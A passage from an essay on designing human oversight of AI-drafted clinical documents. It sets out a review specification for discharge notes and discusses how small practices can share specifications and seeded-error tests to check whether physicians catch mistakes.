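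The test points to the checklist as the thing to change. The company could have ordinary software list every allergy, prescription and outstanding test from the record beside the draft, and then repeat the test with new notes, because physicians may remember the old ones. The finished specification might look like this:

| Setting | Discharge notes |
|---|---|
| Reviewer qualification | The treating physician; a senior colleague countersigns until she has passed a seeded test |
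| Evidence standard | Find every item on the automatic list in the draft; confirm each procedure; sign the exact version that leaves |
| Escalation route | Senior physician for diagnoses, pharmacist or named night cover for doses, clinical director for repeated faults |
| Turnaround | Before the patient leaves, and within 30 minutes of the draft; otherwise a short handwritten note |
| Reasons to revise | A software update, a lower catch rate for any type of error, or more than six notes waiting for one physician |

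### Small organisations and shared specifications

Writing and testing a specification for each job takes time that a small organisation may not have. A simple checklist would be quicker, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* warns that it may not work. Suppose a full specification, including its test, takes five working days. A company with forty AI tools would need 200 days, or most of one employee's year. A manager could reasonably ask whether those days would be better spent reviewing AI output.

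Most of the forty tools will not need separate treatment, however. Two jobs can share a specification if they produce the same kinds of error, the same people can detect those errors from the same evidence, and harm would begin about equally soon. Discharge notes could share one with outpatient clinic letters, except that the letters can wait until the next day. Discharge notes could not share one with a tool that summarises the same records for an insurer, because the harm there would come from a wrongful refusal and the reviewer would need to know what the policy covers.

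If the forty tools fall into six groups, the specifications take 30 days. Checking that each tool belongs in its group takes another half day per tool, or 20 days, for a total of 50 days instead of 200. The groups may be wrong, and seeded errors can expose that too. If physicians catch 90% of the seeded errors in discharge notes but 50% in clinic letters, the letters need their own specification.

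Sharing can also extend beyond one organisation. A practice with two physicians cannot prepare hundreds of convincing false notes, and it would have too few results to interpret reliably. Twenty such practices could use one set of test notes and pool their results. They could also ask the software provider to supply the set, as AESIA suggests for its forced-error mode. Each practice would still have to name its own people to handle escalated cases, and with only two physicians it may have to arrange this with a nearby hospital.

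The objection is strongest where a small organisation wants to use AI for dangerous work and cannot afford a reviewer who can catch its errors. Sharing specifications doesn't solve this, because the organisation still needs a reviewer who meets them. The generalist in the calculation above shows why hiring someone cheaper may not solve it either. It may be better for the organisation to have people do that task and to use AI for jobs where mistakes are easy to see and undo.
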